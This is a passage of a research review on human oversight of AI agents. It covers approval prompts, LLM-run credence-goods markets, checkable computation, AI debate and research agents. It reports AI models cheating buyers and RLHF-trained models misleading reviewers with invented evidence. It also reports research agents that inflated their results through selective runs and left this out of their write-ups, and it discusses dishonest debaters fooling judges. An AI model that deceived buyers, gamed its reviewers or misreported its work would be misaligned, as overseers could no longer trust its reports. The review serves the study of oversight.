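Two other experiments recorded wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked, and 7 went beyond the request, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

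Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94.1% of the necessary actions, spending about eight seconds on each action. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, although the testers presumably knew more about software. The difference could be because the prompts described each action in plain language, because the day was short, or because more than a third of the actions were overreach.

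Another group saw prompts for only ten actions, which a language model had selected in advance. The ten included all seven cases of overreach, but participants blocked only 53.9% of them. Cutting the number of prompts almost in half did not appear to make people more careful.

A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. As a result, this group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how well they were protected.

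Yan counted every approval of an action outside the request as a failure to block overreach, but participants may have welcomed some of those actions. For example, in the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. The true rate of mistakes is therefore probably lower than the reported rate.

Some bad actions look harmless on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only if they know how the agent made the file.

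Hossain and colleagues showed 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information:

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
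| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, may have helped further. It did better than the log by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a benefit of 19.7 points to a harm of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with or without the stated consequence.

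Participants who saw the consequence also judged their own accuracy slightly better than those who saw the log. This is encouraging given the misplaced confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found, but participants saw only correct statements. Hossain and colleagues note that a confident but wrong summary could cause the overreliance it is meant to prevent, and they have not yet tested one.

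### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Sometimes the problem comes from the website rather than the agent. Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box that agrees to share personal data. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web agent, on eight other tasks by watching recordings of it. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as refusal.

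Tang and colleagues write that supervising the agent improved people's avoidance of manipulations in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates show an improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a decline in 2. Averaged over all the tasks, people avoided 72% of the manipulations when working alone and 85% when supervising the agent. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for boxes already ticked, but fell from 40% to 25% for sites that misleadingly asked people to register.

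These figures compare a supervised agent with a person working alone, so much of the improvement may come from the agent itself. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask on the other five. Participants supervising the agent avoided 98% of the manipulations on those 11 sites but only 54% on the five where it had needed help. People working alone avoided 33% on the same five, so supervision may still have helped there.

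Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had chosen and never noticed the alternatives. When asked, participants said they had not noticed a manipulation 66% of the time when supervising and 59% of the time when working alone. One participant accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then looked at the site again and decided the bags might be too small.

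Skipping the recording counted as avoiding the manipulation, even if it left the task undone. Every site contained a dark pattern, so the study could not measure how often a cautious supervisor would stop an agent unnecessarily.

### Comparing the detection rates

A rough way to compare these results is to use the earlier example, in which a good action gains 10, a bad one loses 40 and asking a question loses 1. For an agent that is right nine times in ten, acting without asking is worth 5 on average. The table shows what asking would be worth if users made mistakes at the rates measured in each study.

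| Kind of review | Bad proposals stopped | Good proposals refused | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting a plan, He and colleagues | 13% | 13% | 3.4 |
| Approving a command, Anthropic | 14% | Not reported | 4.5 at most |
| Short description, Hossain and colleagues | 45% | 8% | 5.1 |
| Consequence stated, Hossain and colleagues | 76% | 14% | 5.8 |
| Approving every action, Yan | 60% | 6% | 5.9 |
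| Finished answers with the new display, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 54% | 0% | 6.2 |

The reviewers who caught the most bad proposals do not have the best overall results, because they also refused more good ones, and nine in ten proposals are good in this example. The table favors slow review methods because it ignores the difference in time between an eight-second glance and four minutes of reading. It also counts distrust of a plan as a refusal.

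The studies differed in how common bad proposals were. Half the answers or requests were bad in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, as they usually are in practice. None of these experiments varied only how common bad proposals were, so the higher rates may not carry over to daily use.

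Reviewers can miss an error because they do not look or because they cannot recognise it. Anthropic's testers could probably have recognised a clearly dangerous command if they had read it carefully, so an automatic check or fewer prompts might help when reviewers do not look. The participants who spent four minutes on each finished answer did look, but still missed almost half of the errors. Better information helped in the invoice example because the reviewers lacked a fact that the system could supply.

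These studies all used errors that a careful person could in principle find in the request, the log or the website. People are likely to catch a smaller share of errors in a tax deduction or a car repair, where an ordinary user might read everything and still not know whether the result is right. Participants were also given a reviewer's role from the start, so the experiments cannot show whether people who are unable to judge the results would do better to leave the decision to the agent.

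## Experiments on delegating when quality cannot be judged

Someone who takes a car to a garage delegates both the diagnosis and the repair, and decides only whether to go. Laboratory markets for credence goods recreate this situation, so researchers can use them to study how people fare when they delegate without being able to judge the service. In the newest experiments, a language model does the seller's work, and sometimes the buyer's too.

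### Which rule protects buyers

For *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had 936 students trade in groups of four buyers and four sellers for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer is equally likely to have a small or a large problem and doesn't know which. The seller posts a price for a basic treatment and a price for a thorough one. If the buyer agrees to trade, the seller learns what the problem is, provides one of the treatments and charges one of the two prices. The basic treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while the thorough one costs 6 and solves both kinds. The buyer receives 10 if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't, but pays the seller either way. Anyone who doesn't trade gets 1.6.

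The experiment varied two rules separately. Under liability, the seller must solve the problem but may charge either price. Under verifiability, the seller may provide either treatment but must charge that treatment's price. Verifiability gives the buyer the equivalent of a complete and honest activity log.

In theory, either rule is enough. Without either rule, a selfish seller always provides the basic treatment and charges the higher price. The buyer gains 5 minus that price on average, so no buyer should pay more than 3, and at 3 the seller earns only 1 and would rather not trade. Under liability, both sides gain at a price of 8. Under verifiability, sellers can remove the temptation to cheat by charging 6 for the basic treatment and 10 for the thorough one, because they earn 4 either way.

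When each buyer faced one anonymous seller, the results were:

| | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Large problems that got only the basic treatment | 53% | 60% | None | None |
| Share of the possible gains from trade | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Buyer's average profit | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

Liability protected buyers, but verifiability barely helped them. Without liability, buyers would have earned more by never trading, but they learned this slowly. After a bad experience, 32% traded again in the next round, compared with 57% after a good one.

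Verifiability failed partly because only about 4% of the price pairs sellers posted let them be honest without losing profit. The most common pair was 6 and 8, which splits the gains equally if the seller is honest but earns the seller 4 on the basic treatment and only 2 on the thorough one.

Sellers were not always honest, even when the prices meant that honesty cost them nothing. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 from either treatment. A buyer with a small problem gains 6 from the basic treatment and 2 from the thorough one. Sellers still gave these buyers the thorough treatment 38% of the time, which wasted 4 and left both sides with 2. The researchers think some sellers dislike earning less than the buyer. But 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds when no rule required it.

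Reputation and competition were poor substitutes for liability. When neither rule applied, letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before raised the share who traded from 45% to 63%. It also reduced overcharging from 88% to 62% of the cases where it was possible, but sellers left large problems unsolved about as often. The researchers suggest that sellers' chance to build a reputation may make buyers too trusting. Competition between sellers lowered prices and raised the share who traded to 73%, but the market achieved only 13% of the possible gains.

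Buyers in these markets had advantages that many real buyers lack. They could work out from their earnings whether the seller had solved the problem, while someone who hires a tax preparer may never find out whether the return was right. The software also made it impossible for sellers to break the liability rule. Real liability depends on proving a bad outcome, and a court cannot easily measure whether a patient is still in pain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that guaranteeing the result protects buyers better than recording what the seller did, but it doesn't show how much a real liability law would achieve.

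### Letting buyers see the agent's objective

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran a similar market online. Each buyer saw the prices of four sellers and either chose a seller or stayed out. Some buyers faced human sellers, while others faced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model instructed to maximise the payoff of the person it was selling for.

With neither rule in force, 66% of buyers approached a human seller and 44% to 50% approached the model. About 30% of human sellers intended to cheat at least one buyer, while the model always provided the basic treatment and charged the higher price. Four buyers together earned 7.4 from human sellers, 6.4 if they stayed out, and at most 3.6 from the model, so they had good reason to avoid it. Sellers earned more with the model, so they have a reason to use it.

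Buyers could also be wrong to trust the model. Erlei gave one version of it 300 records of human buyers' choices. Under verifiability, this version charged 4 and 8, so it had nothing to gain by cheating. Buyers approached it as often as human sellers, but it gave them all the basic treatment.

In the next experiment, about 300 human sellers could delegate pricing, diagnosis and treatment to the model, and a large majority did. The share rose by 6 to 9 percentage points when sellers could choose the model's objective. The most popular choices were the seller's own payoff and the total payoff of both sides, and about 20% of those who delegated chose fairness.

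A further 610 buyers then saw the prices and whether each seller had delegated. Some of them also saw the model's objective. With neither rule in force, the results were:

| Model's objective | Shown to buyers? | Buyers who approached a seller | Share of possible income | Income per buyer | Income per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the seller | Yes | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the seller | No | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
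| Always the seller's payoff | Yes | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the seller's payoff | No | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Showing buyers the objective helped because prices alone were misleading. The selfish model charged 3 and 5, while the model that maximised the total payoff charged 4 and 8. A buyer who chose the cheaper model always received the basic treatment for 5 and gained nothing on average, whereas honest service at 4 and 8 gives a buyer an average gain of 4. When sellers chose the objective and buyers couldn't see it, 53% of buyers went to a selfish model and 20% to one that maximised the total. When buyers could see it, the shares were 11% and 58%.

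Buyers therefore did much better when they knew the model's objective, even without judging any treatments. The effect was about as large under verifiability, where the share of possible income rose from 52% to 72%. Under liability, where buyers faced less risk, the differences were not statistically reliable. Erlei estimates that visible objectives raised the share of possible income by about 20 percentage points and that liability raised it by about 35.

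Every objective that buyers saw in the experiment was true, but real sellers would have a reason to lie, since sellers in the experiment earned most when a selfish model's objective stayed hidden. Erlei expects buyers to dismiss sellers' claims about a model's objective unless regulation makes them credible. The sellers also chose their objectives without knowing that buyers might see them, so the experiment doesn't show which ones they would choose if they knew.

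Buyers must also work out what an objective implies. In simulations under liability, the model that maximised the total payoff overcharged buyers 92% of the time, because overcharging moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total. Ordinary customers may find this reasoning too difficult. In the surveys for the market with human sellers, comprehension questions screened out around 60% of the people who started.

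### Agents that buy as well as sell

A buyer who cannot judge a service might send an agent to buy it. When Erlei had Claude play both the buying agents and the sellers, no buying agent approached a seller if sellers were not liable, and all of them did if sellers were liable. Without liability, the buying agents avoided fraud but also avoided honest sellers, because they could not see which sellers had instructions to be fair.

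In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and added 16-round markets. In single-round markets with neither rule, buying agents again stayed out of the market unless the sellers aimed to maximise the total payoff and charged extremely low prices. In the longer markets, competition lowered prices, and almost all buying agents were trading by the fourth round. But sellers instructed to maximise their own payoff kept providing the basic treatment and charging the higher price.

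The buying agents focused mainly on whether prices were low and gave little weight to the incentives those prices created for sellers. Reputation had no consistent effect on their earnings. When sellers were selfish, the buying agents earned 160 if they could not identify sellers but only 55 if they could, because they kept returning to sellers who had cheated them. When sellers had no stated objective, the buying agents earned 103 if they could not identify sellers and 184 if they could. By comparison, four buyers who stayed out for all 16 rounds would have earned 102 in total.

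Verifiability again had little effect, and the sellers' objectives mattered most. When sellers aimed for fairness or the highest total payoff, the markets produced an income of 340 to 350 out of a possible 384, and most of that income went to buyers. Sellers who maximised the total payoff lost money, which no real business could sustain.

Each study used one model and a particular set of prompts, and newer models may reason better about sellers' incentives. The results do show that using an agent does not by itself make up for a buyer's lack of information, since the agent may also be unable to tell whether a treatment was necessary.

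### Expecting the agent to choose as you would

Users who cannot see an agent's objective have to guess it. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, measured how well people guess. They asked 300 Americans to make nine decisions with small sums at stake, and then to predict what an AI chatbot would choose when making the same decisions for a human user. Participants earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the average choice of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

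| Decision | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens out of 100 given to a stranger | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens out of 100 bet on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens out of 200 bet on an even chance of getting back 2.5 times as much | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

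People expected the model to behave much like a person. In eight of the nine decisions, the average prediction was only 8% to 20% of the way from the human average to the model's actual choice. In the remaining one, the bet at 35%, the average prediction differed from the human average in the wrong direction.

Participants also expected the model to resemble them personally. Someone who bet 10 tokens more than average at 35% predicted that the model would bet about 3.7 tokens more. The model could not have matched individual tastes, since its prompt contained no information about any individual user. People who had used AI more did not make this mistake noticeably less often.

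The participants made predictions but did not delegate anything. The effect on delegation comes from a mathematical model in the same paper. In the model, a user can delegate a decision, put effort into studying it, or make a rough guess. As in the insurance example, the loss is the square of the gap between the choice made and the best choice for that user.

Suppose a user's ideal choice differs from the average person's by 1, and the AI's choice also differs from the average person's ideal by 1, equally often in either direction. Delegating then loses 2 on average. A user who notices only 15% of the AI's bias, and expects the AI to share 40% of their own difference from the average person, will expect a loss of about 0.38. These percentages are typical of the experiment's results. If studying the decision takes effort worth 1 and a rough guess loses 3, the user should study it but will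 delegate.

A better AI can make such a user worse off. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, a rough guess loses 1, and studying the decision takes too much effort. A user who notices only a fifth of the AI's bias will avoid an AI with a bias of 5.1, because the expected loss seems to be 1.04. If the bias falls to 4.9, the expected loss seems to be 0.96, so the user delegates but actually loses 24.

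In most of the models of advice and delegation described earlier, users know the agent's bias and can allow for it. These results suggest that many would allow for too little of it. GPT-4o is an old model, and an agent with access to years of a user's messages could match that user more closely. But He, Shorrer and Xia expect people to keep projecting their own tastes onto AI as models improve, because people with different tastes made different predictions about the same model.

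### What people want to approve

Whether people ask for control where they most need it also matters. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students did five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files and send email. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent, wanted it to ask before acting, and wanted to check the result by hand.

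| Task | Trust | Wish to approve | Wish to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check that nothing is missing | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

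The wish to approve was much higher for the email than for any other task, and the difference was reliable even in so small a sample. The paper's text lists the recommendation as the task with the lowest wish to approve, but the assignment check was rated slightly lower.

Most students thought the email was adequate, but they disliked that OpenClaw had sent it without showing it to them first. All 20 named this as the riskiest part of the task. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have waited for a final review. The paper uses the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent went ahead without permission. In one milder case, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder.

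The students seem to have responded more to whether an action could be undone than to the stakes. Submitting the wrong assignment could hurt a student's grade, but the agent only identified the file and left the student to submit it. The email, however, had already been sent.

But it had also gone to another person, and students rated it the least successful of the five tasks. Everyone did the tasks in the same order. The high rating is also partly a reaction to this version of OpenClaw, which sent emails without a preview. The study therefore can't separate the effect of irreversibility from these other explanations.

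The study is even weaker evidence about checkability, because the students could check every task. The deadline, the internship offers and the assignment were all in files they could open. How much they wanted to check by hand did not differ reliably between tasks, but 20 people are too few to rule out a difference of half a point. A fairer test would vary the two properties separately. For example, the agent could either send an email or save it as a draft, and the email could contain either facts the student knows or technical claims the student can't judge.

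If people do respond mainly to irreversibility, they will ask for approval prompts in some of the right places, such as before an agent sends an email, which anyone can read first. They will also want to approve irreversible actions they cannot judge, where their approval adds little protection. And they may pay too little attention to work that is easy to undo but hard to check, such as filing receipts.

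## Checking work that the checker could not have done

Buyers of credence goods have no good way to test what they bought. For some other kinds of work, a person or a weak computer can test a result that neither could have produced. These tests give near certainty for arithmetic and formal proofs, but nobody has found a test nearly as good for open-ended work such as research.

### A cheap test of an expensive calculation

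Suppose a user asks an agent to multiply two large square tables of numbers, A and B (mathematicians call them matrices), and the agent returns a table C. If the tables have n rows and n columns, repeating the work by the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test:

1. The user draws a random column r of n entries, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.
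2. The user multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result.
3. The user multiplies C by r, which means adding up, in each row of C, the entries that r marks with a 1.
4. If the columns from steps 2 and 3 differ, C is wrong. If they agree, the user draws a new r and tries again.

A trial takes at most about 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, twenty trials take 60 million, or 6% of the work of multiplying the tables. For n = 10,000, they take 0.6%.

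A correct product passes every trial, and a wrong one fails each trial with a probability of at least one half. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in column 7. Take any two versions of r that differ only in their seventh entry. In the row with the nonzero entry, multiplying D by these two versions gives different numbers, so at most one can be zero. At least half of all possible columns therefore reveal the error. The chance that a wrong product passes twenty independent trials is at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million.

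Freivalds' test is much stronger than checking a random sample of the entries. If one entry in a million is wrong, a sample of 300 finds the error 0.03% of the time, while a single trial of the test finds it half the time, because every entry of C can affect the outcome.

The user doesn't need to know whether the agent is honest or how it calculated C, but the agent must not know r before it delivers C. If it did, it could return a wrong table that passes the test. The test also requires exactly one right answer.

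Some everyday tasks are also harder to do than to check. A school timetable can take days to make, but anyone can check in an hour that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. That check doesn't show whether a better timetable is possible.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, calls this kind of theorem proving the purest case of automatic checking. A proof assistant can check an AI-written proof that is too long or too strange for any person to follow, and how persuasive the proof sounds does not affect the result. Users still have to trust the axioms the proof starts from and the program that checks the steps.

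A person still has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. Suppose someone wants a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. They write: "For every number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2." This statement allows p and q to be equal, so an AI can prove it using Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof assistant will accept the result, even though it doesn't show that there are infinitely many twin primes.

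The same problem arises when a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification. A business might ask for software that never pays an invoice twice, and an agent might prove that its program never pays two invoices with the same number. If two suppliers use the same number, the program will not pay one of them. Reading a specification usually takes much less time than reading the code or the proof, but the reader must know how the business works.

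Ding and colleagues find that the results of AI research systems are easiest to audit when the system pairs a model with an automatic check. For example, AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, accepts only methods that are algebraically valid. But most tasks people give service agents have no formal specification, so users who want help checking the results need a less exact kind of check.

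### Debate between two AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such method in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, picks the winner. In training, the winner receives the reward. The hope is that refuting a false claim is easier than defending it.

Suppose an agent reports the total of 1,024 receipts, and the judge has time to read only one. A debate could settle the matter as follows:

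1. The debater defending the total gives separate totals for the first 512 receipts and the last 512. The judge checks that these add up to the original figure.
2. The opposing debater names the half whose total is wrong.
3. The defender splits that half into two groups of 256, and the debate continues in the same way.
4. After ten rounds, one receipt is left. The judge reads it and compares it with the defender's figure.

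If the original total was wrong, then in every round at least one of the two halves must have a wrong total. An opponent who can add will therefore always lead the judge to a receipt the defender has misstated, and the judge only has to do ten additions and read one receipt.

Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters argue perfectly, a judge with a modest amount of computing time can correctly answer any question in a class called PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, such as determining whether the first player can force a win in certain board games with a limited number of moves. A single adviser who supplies evidence can convince the same judge only of answers that have a short, easily checked proof.

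The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. Each debater must find the best available argument and try only to win, so the two can't cooperate against the judge. The judge must evaluate the final step correctly, and the question must have a precise answer. In practice, judges have biases that debaters can learn to exploit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that theoretical work has shown that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win.

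Debate has another problem if we drop the assumption of perfect debaters. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that one part is false but neither side can work out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and uses prime testing as an example. Suppose a number several hundred digits long is the product of two large primes, and a debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these 100 claims is false. The opponent can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but finding the false claim would mean finding the factor, which may be too hard for both debaters. If the opponent guesses, it picks the right range only 1% of the time.

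The paper's proposed solution is to have the opponent estimate a probability for each part instead of naming the false one. In this example, the opponent would give each claim a 99% chance of being true, which fits its view that exactly one is false. To win, the first debater has to show that an estimate is badly wrong. It can't do that without knowing where the factor is, because the estimate for any range without a factor is off by only one percentage point. If it splits one range into another 100 parts, the estimates are off by only a hundredth of a point.

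With this change, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if what the paper calls stability assumptions hold. Roughly, small errors in the estimates for the parts must not change the answer to the whole question. Many legal and scientific arguments may not meet that condition, since one failed step in a long chain can undermine the conclusion.

### AI critics

A simpler arrangement uses one AI system to produce the work and another to criticise it. The critic points to a specific fault in the answer, such as a line of code that fails when a list is empty, and a judge checks whether the fault is real. A person who couldn't have found the fault may still be able to confirm it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, a judge sees the problem, the proposed answer and the critic's argument, and its verdict is used to train the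 stronger model.

In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested critics of this kind, using models that are now several generations old. The critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms.

Critics help least when the judge can't check the criticism. If a critic says that a tax deduction doesn't apply, a user without tax knowledge has two conflicting opinions and little basis for choosing between them. A critic that finds no errors gives only weak reassurance, particularly if it is the same model as the agent and so is likely to miss the same errors.

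*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 comparison by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. For a given gap in skill, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the other system grew stronger.

### How well people judge debates

The early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had human judges answer questions about a story that the judges couldn't read but the debaters could read and quote. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in a similar setup. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. These results are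 now mostly of historical interest, because quotations from a hidden text give the judge a kind of evidence that many real disputes lack. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when AI judges had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

More recent experiments have used questions on which people already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either two debaters or a single adviser. The debaters and advisers were all GPT-4o with access to scientific sources, and the single adviser again argued for a randomly chosen side.

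Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, as debate topics. Each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

| Experiment | Help for the judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
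| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both studies, and a single adviser did not. Even with debate, judges were still far from reliable. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The 57.6% in Carro and colleagues' study is 53 right answers out of 92, which is not reliably better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

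The biggest danger of a single adviser was talking people out of correct beliefs. In Rahman and colleagues' study, when judges were right at first and the adviser argued against them, only 49% were still right at the end. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with an adviser, compared with 9% of debates.

Whether a user should prefer a debate depends on how often a single adviser would be right. The published breakdown implies that judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If judges responded the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be right 79% of the time, compared with 70% with debate. If they accepted everything it said, they would be right 90% of the time. On these figures, a single adviser beats debate once it is right more than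 about 70% of the time. Debate therefore seems more useful when an agent may be arguing for the wrong side than for routine work by an agent that is usually right.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers with help from an AI they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It concludes that it is hard to give people meaningful help with such judgments.

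Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model would make debate much cheaper, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. Panels of AI judges did not reliably help either. When the judges on a panel were copies of the same model, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The reverse was true on panels of different models.

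### Training on human approval

If people can't tell good answers from bad ones, training a model on their approval may teach it to seem right rather than be right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve. The reward usually comes from an automatic score that imitates human approval, because asking a person about every answer would take too long.

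One model answered questions about long stories, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them. Another wrote short programs, and ten experienced student programmers had ten minutes to test each one. Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. Detection rates fell sharply:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers caught before training | Wrong answers caught after training |
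|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | A score based on human judgments of similar answers | 59% | 35% |
| Story questions | A score based on general human preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 70% | 52% |

The reviewers put in at least as much effort after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence for them. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote, even when they failed more of the full set of tests. The reviewers' tests were simple and predictable, so passing them was little evidence that the rest of the program was correct. Freivalds' test avoids this weakness by choosing r at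 random.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the training. To save memory, the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. It also never gave the stories to the scoring model. The model being trained could therefore still learn to give answers that sounded right, but could rarely learn to give correct ones.

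They then repeated the training for one of the three settings with a newer model, full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. They did not repeat the part with human reviewers or retrain the models for the other two settings. They did find that the programming experiment had also cut off about a third of its problem descriptions. They still think the general risk is real, but that the original experiment greatly exaggerates it.

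Replying in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic. They point out that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts and real reviewers don't have time to compare every answer with a long document. They also maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

The critique seems right that the experiment can't show what ordinary, well-run training does, but people still caught fewer errors after this training. The flaw also makes the result more relevant to users who can't check the work, because a scoring model that isn't given the story is in much the same position as a car owner judging a mechanic's explanation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

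### Agents that do research

Open-ended research is hard to check because no test settles whether a question was worth asking or whether the evidence supports the answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI in which one part of the task could be measured. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised processors to invent a way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with those of a method from a recent paper, which neither model had seen.

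GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after the researchers adjusted for how much it slowed training and excluded improvements outside the task. Claude Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but did not fully solve the task.

Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that this would inflate the scores. Claude Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. Both also presented existing ideas as new.

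Choosing the best of several runs can make a useless method look good. If scores follow a bell curve around the same average, the best of 10 runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above it. Readers can allow for this only if they know there were 10 runs. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such an agent's research carefully, which takes away much of the benefit of delegating it.

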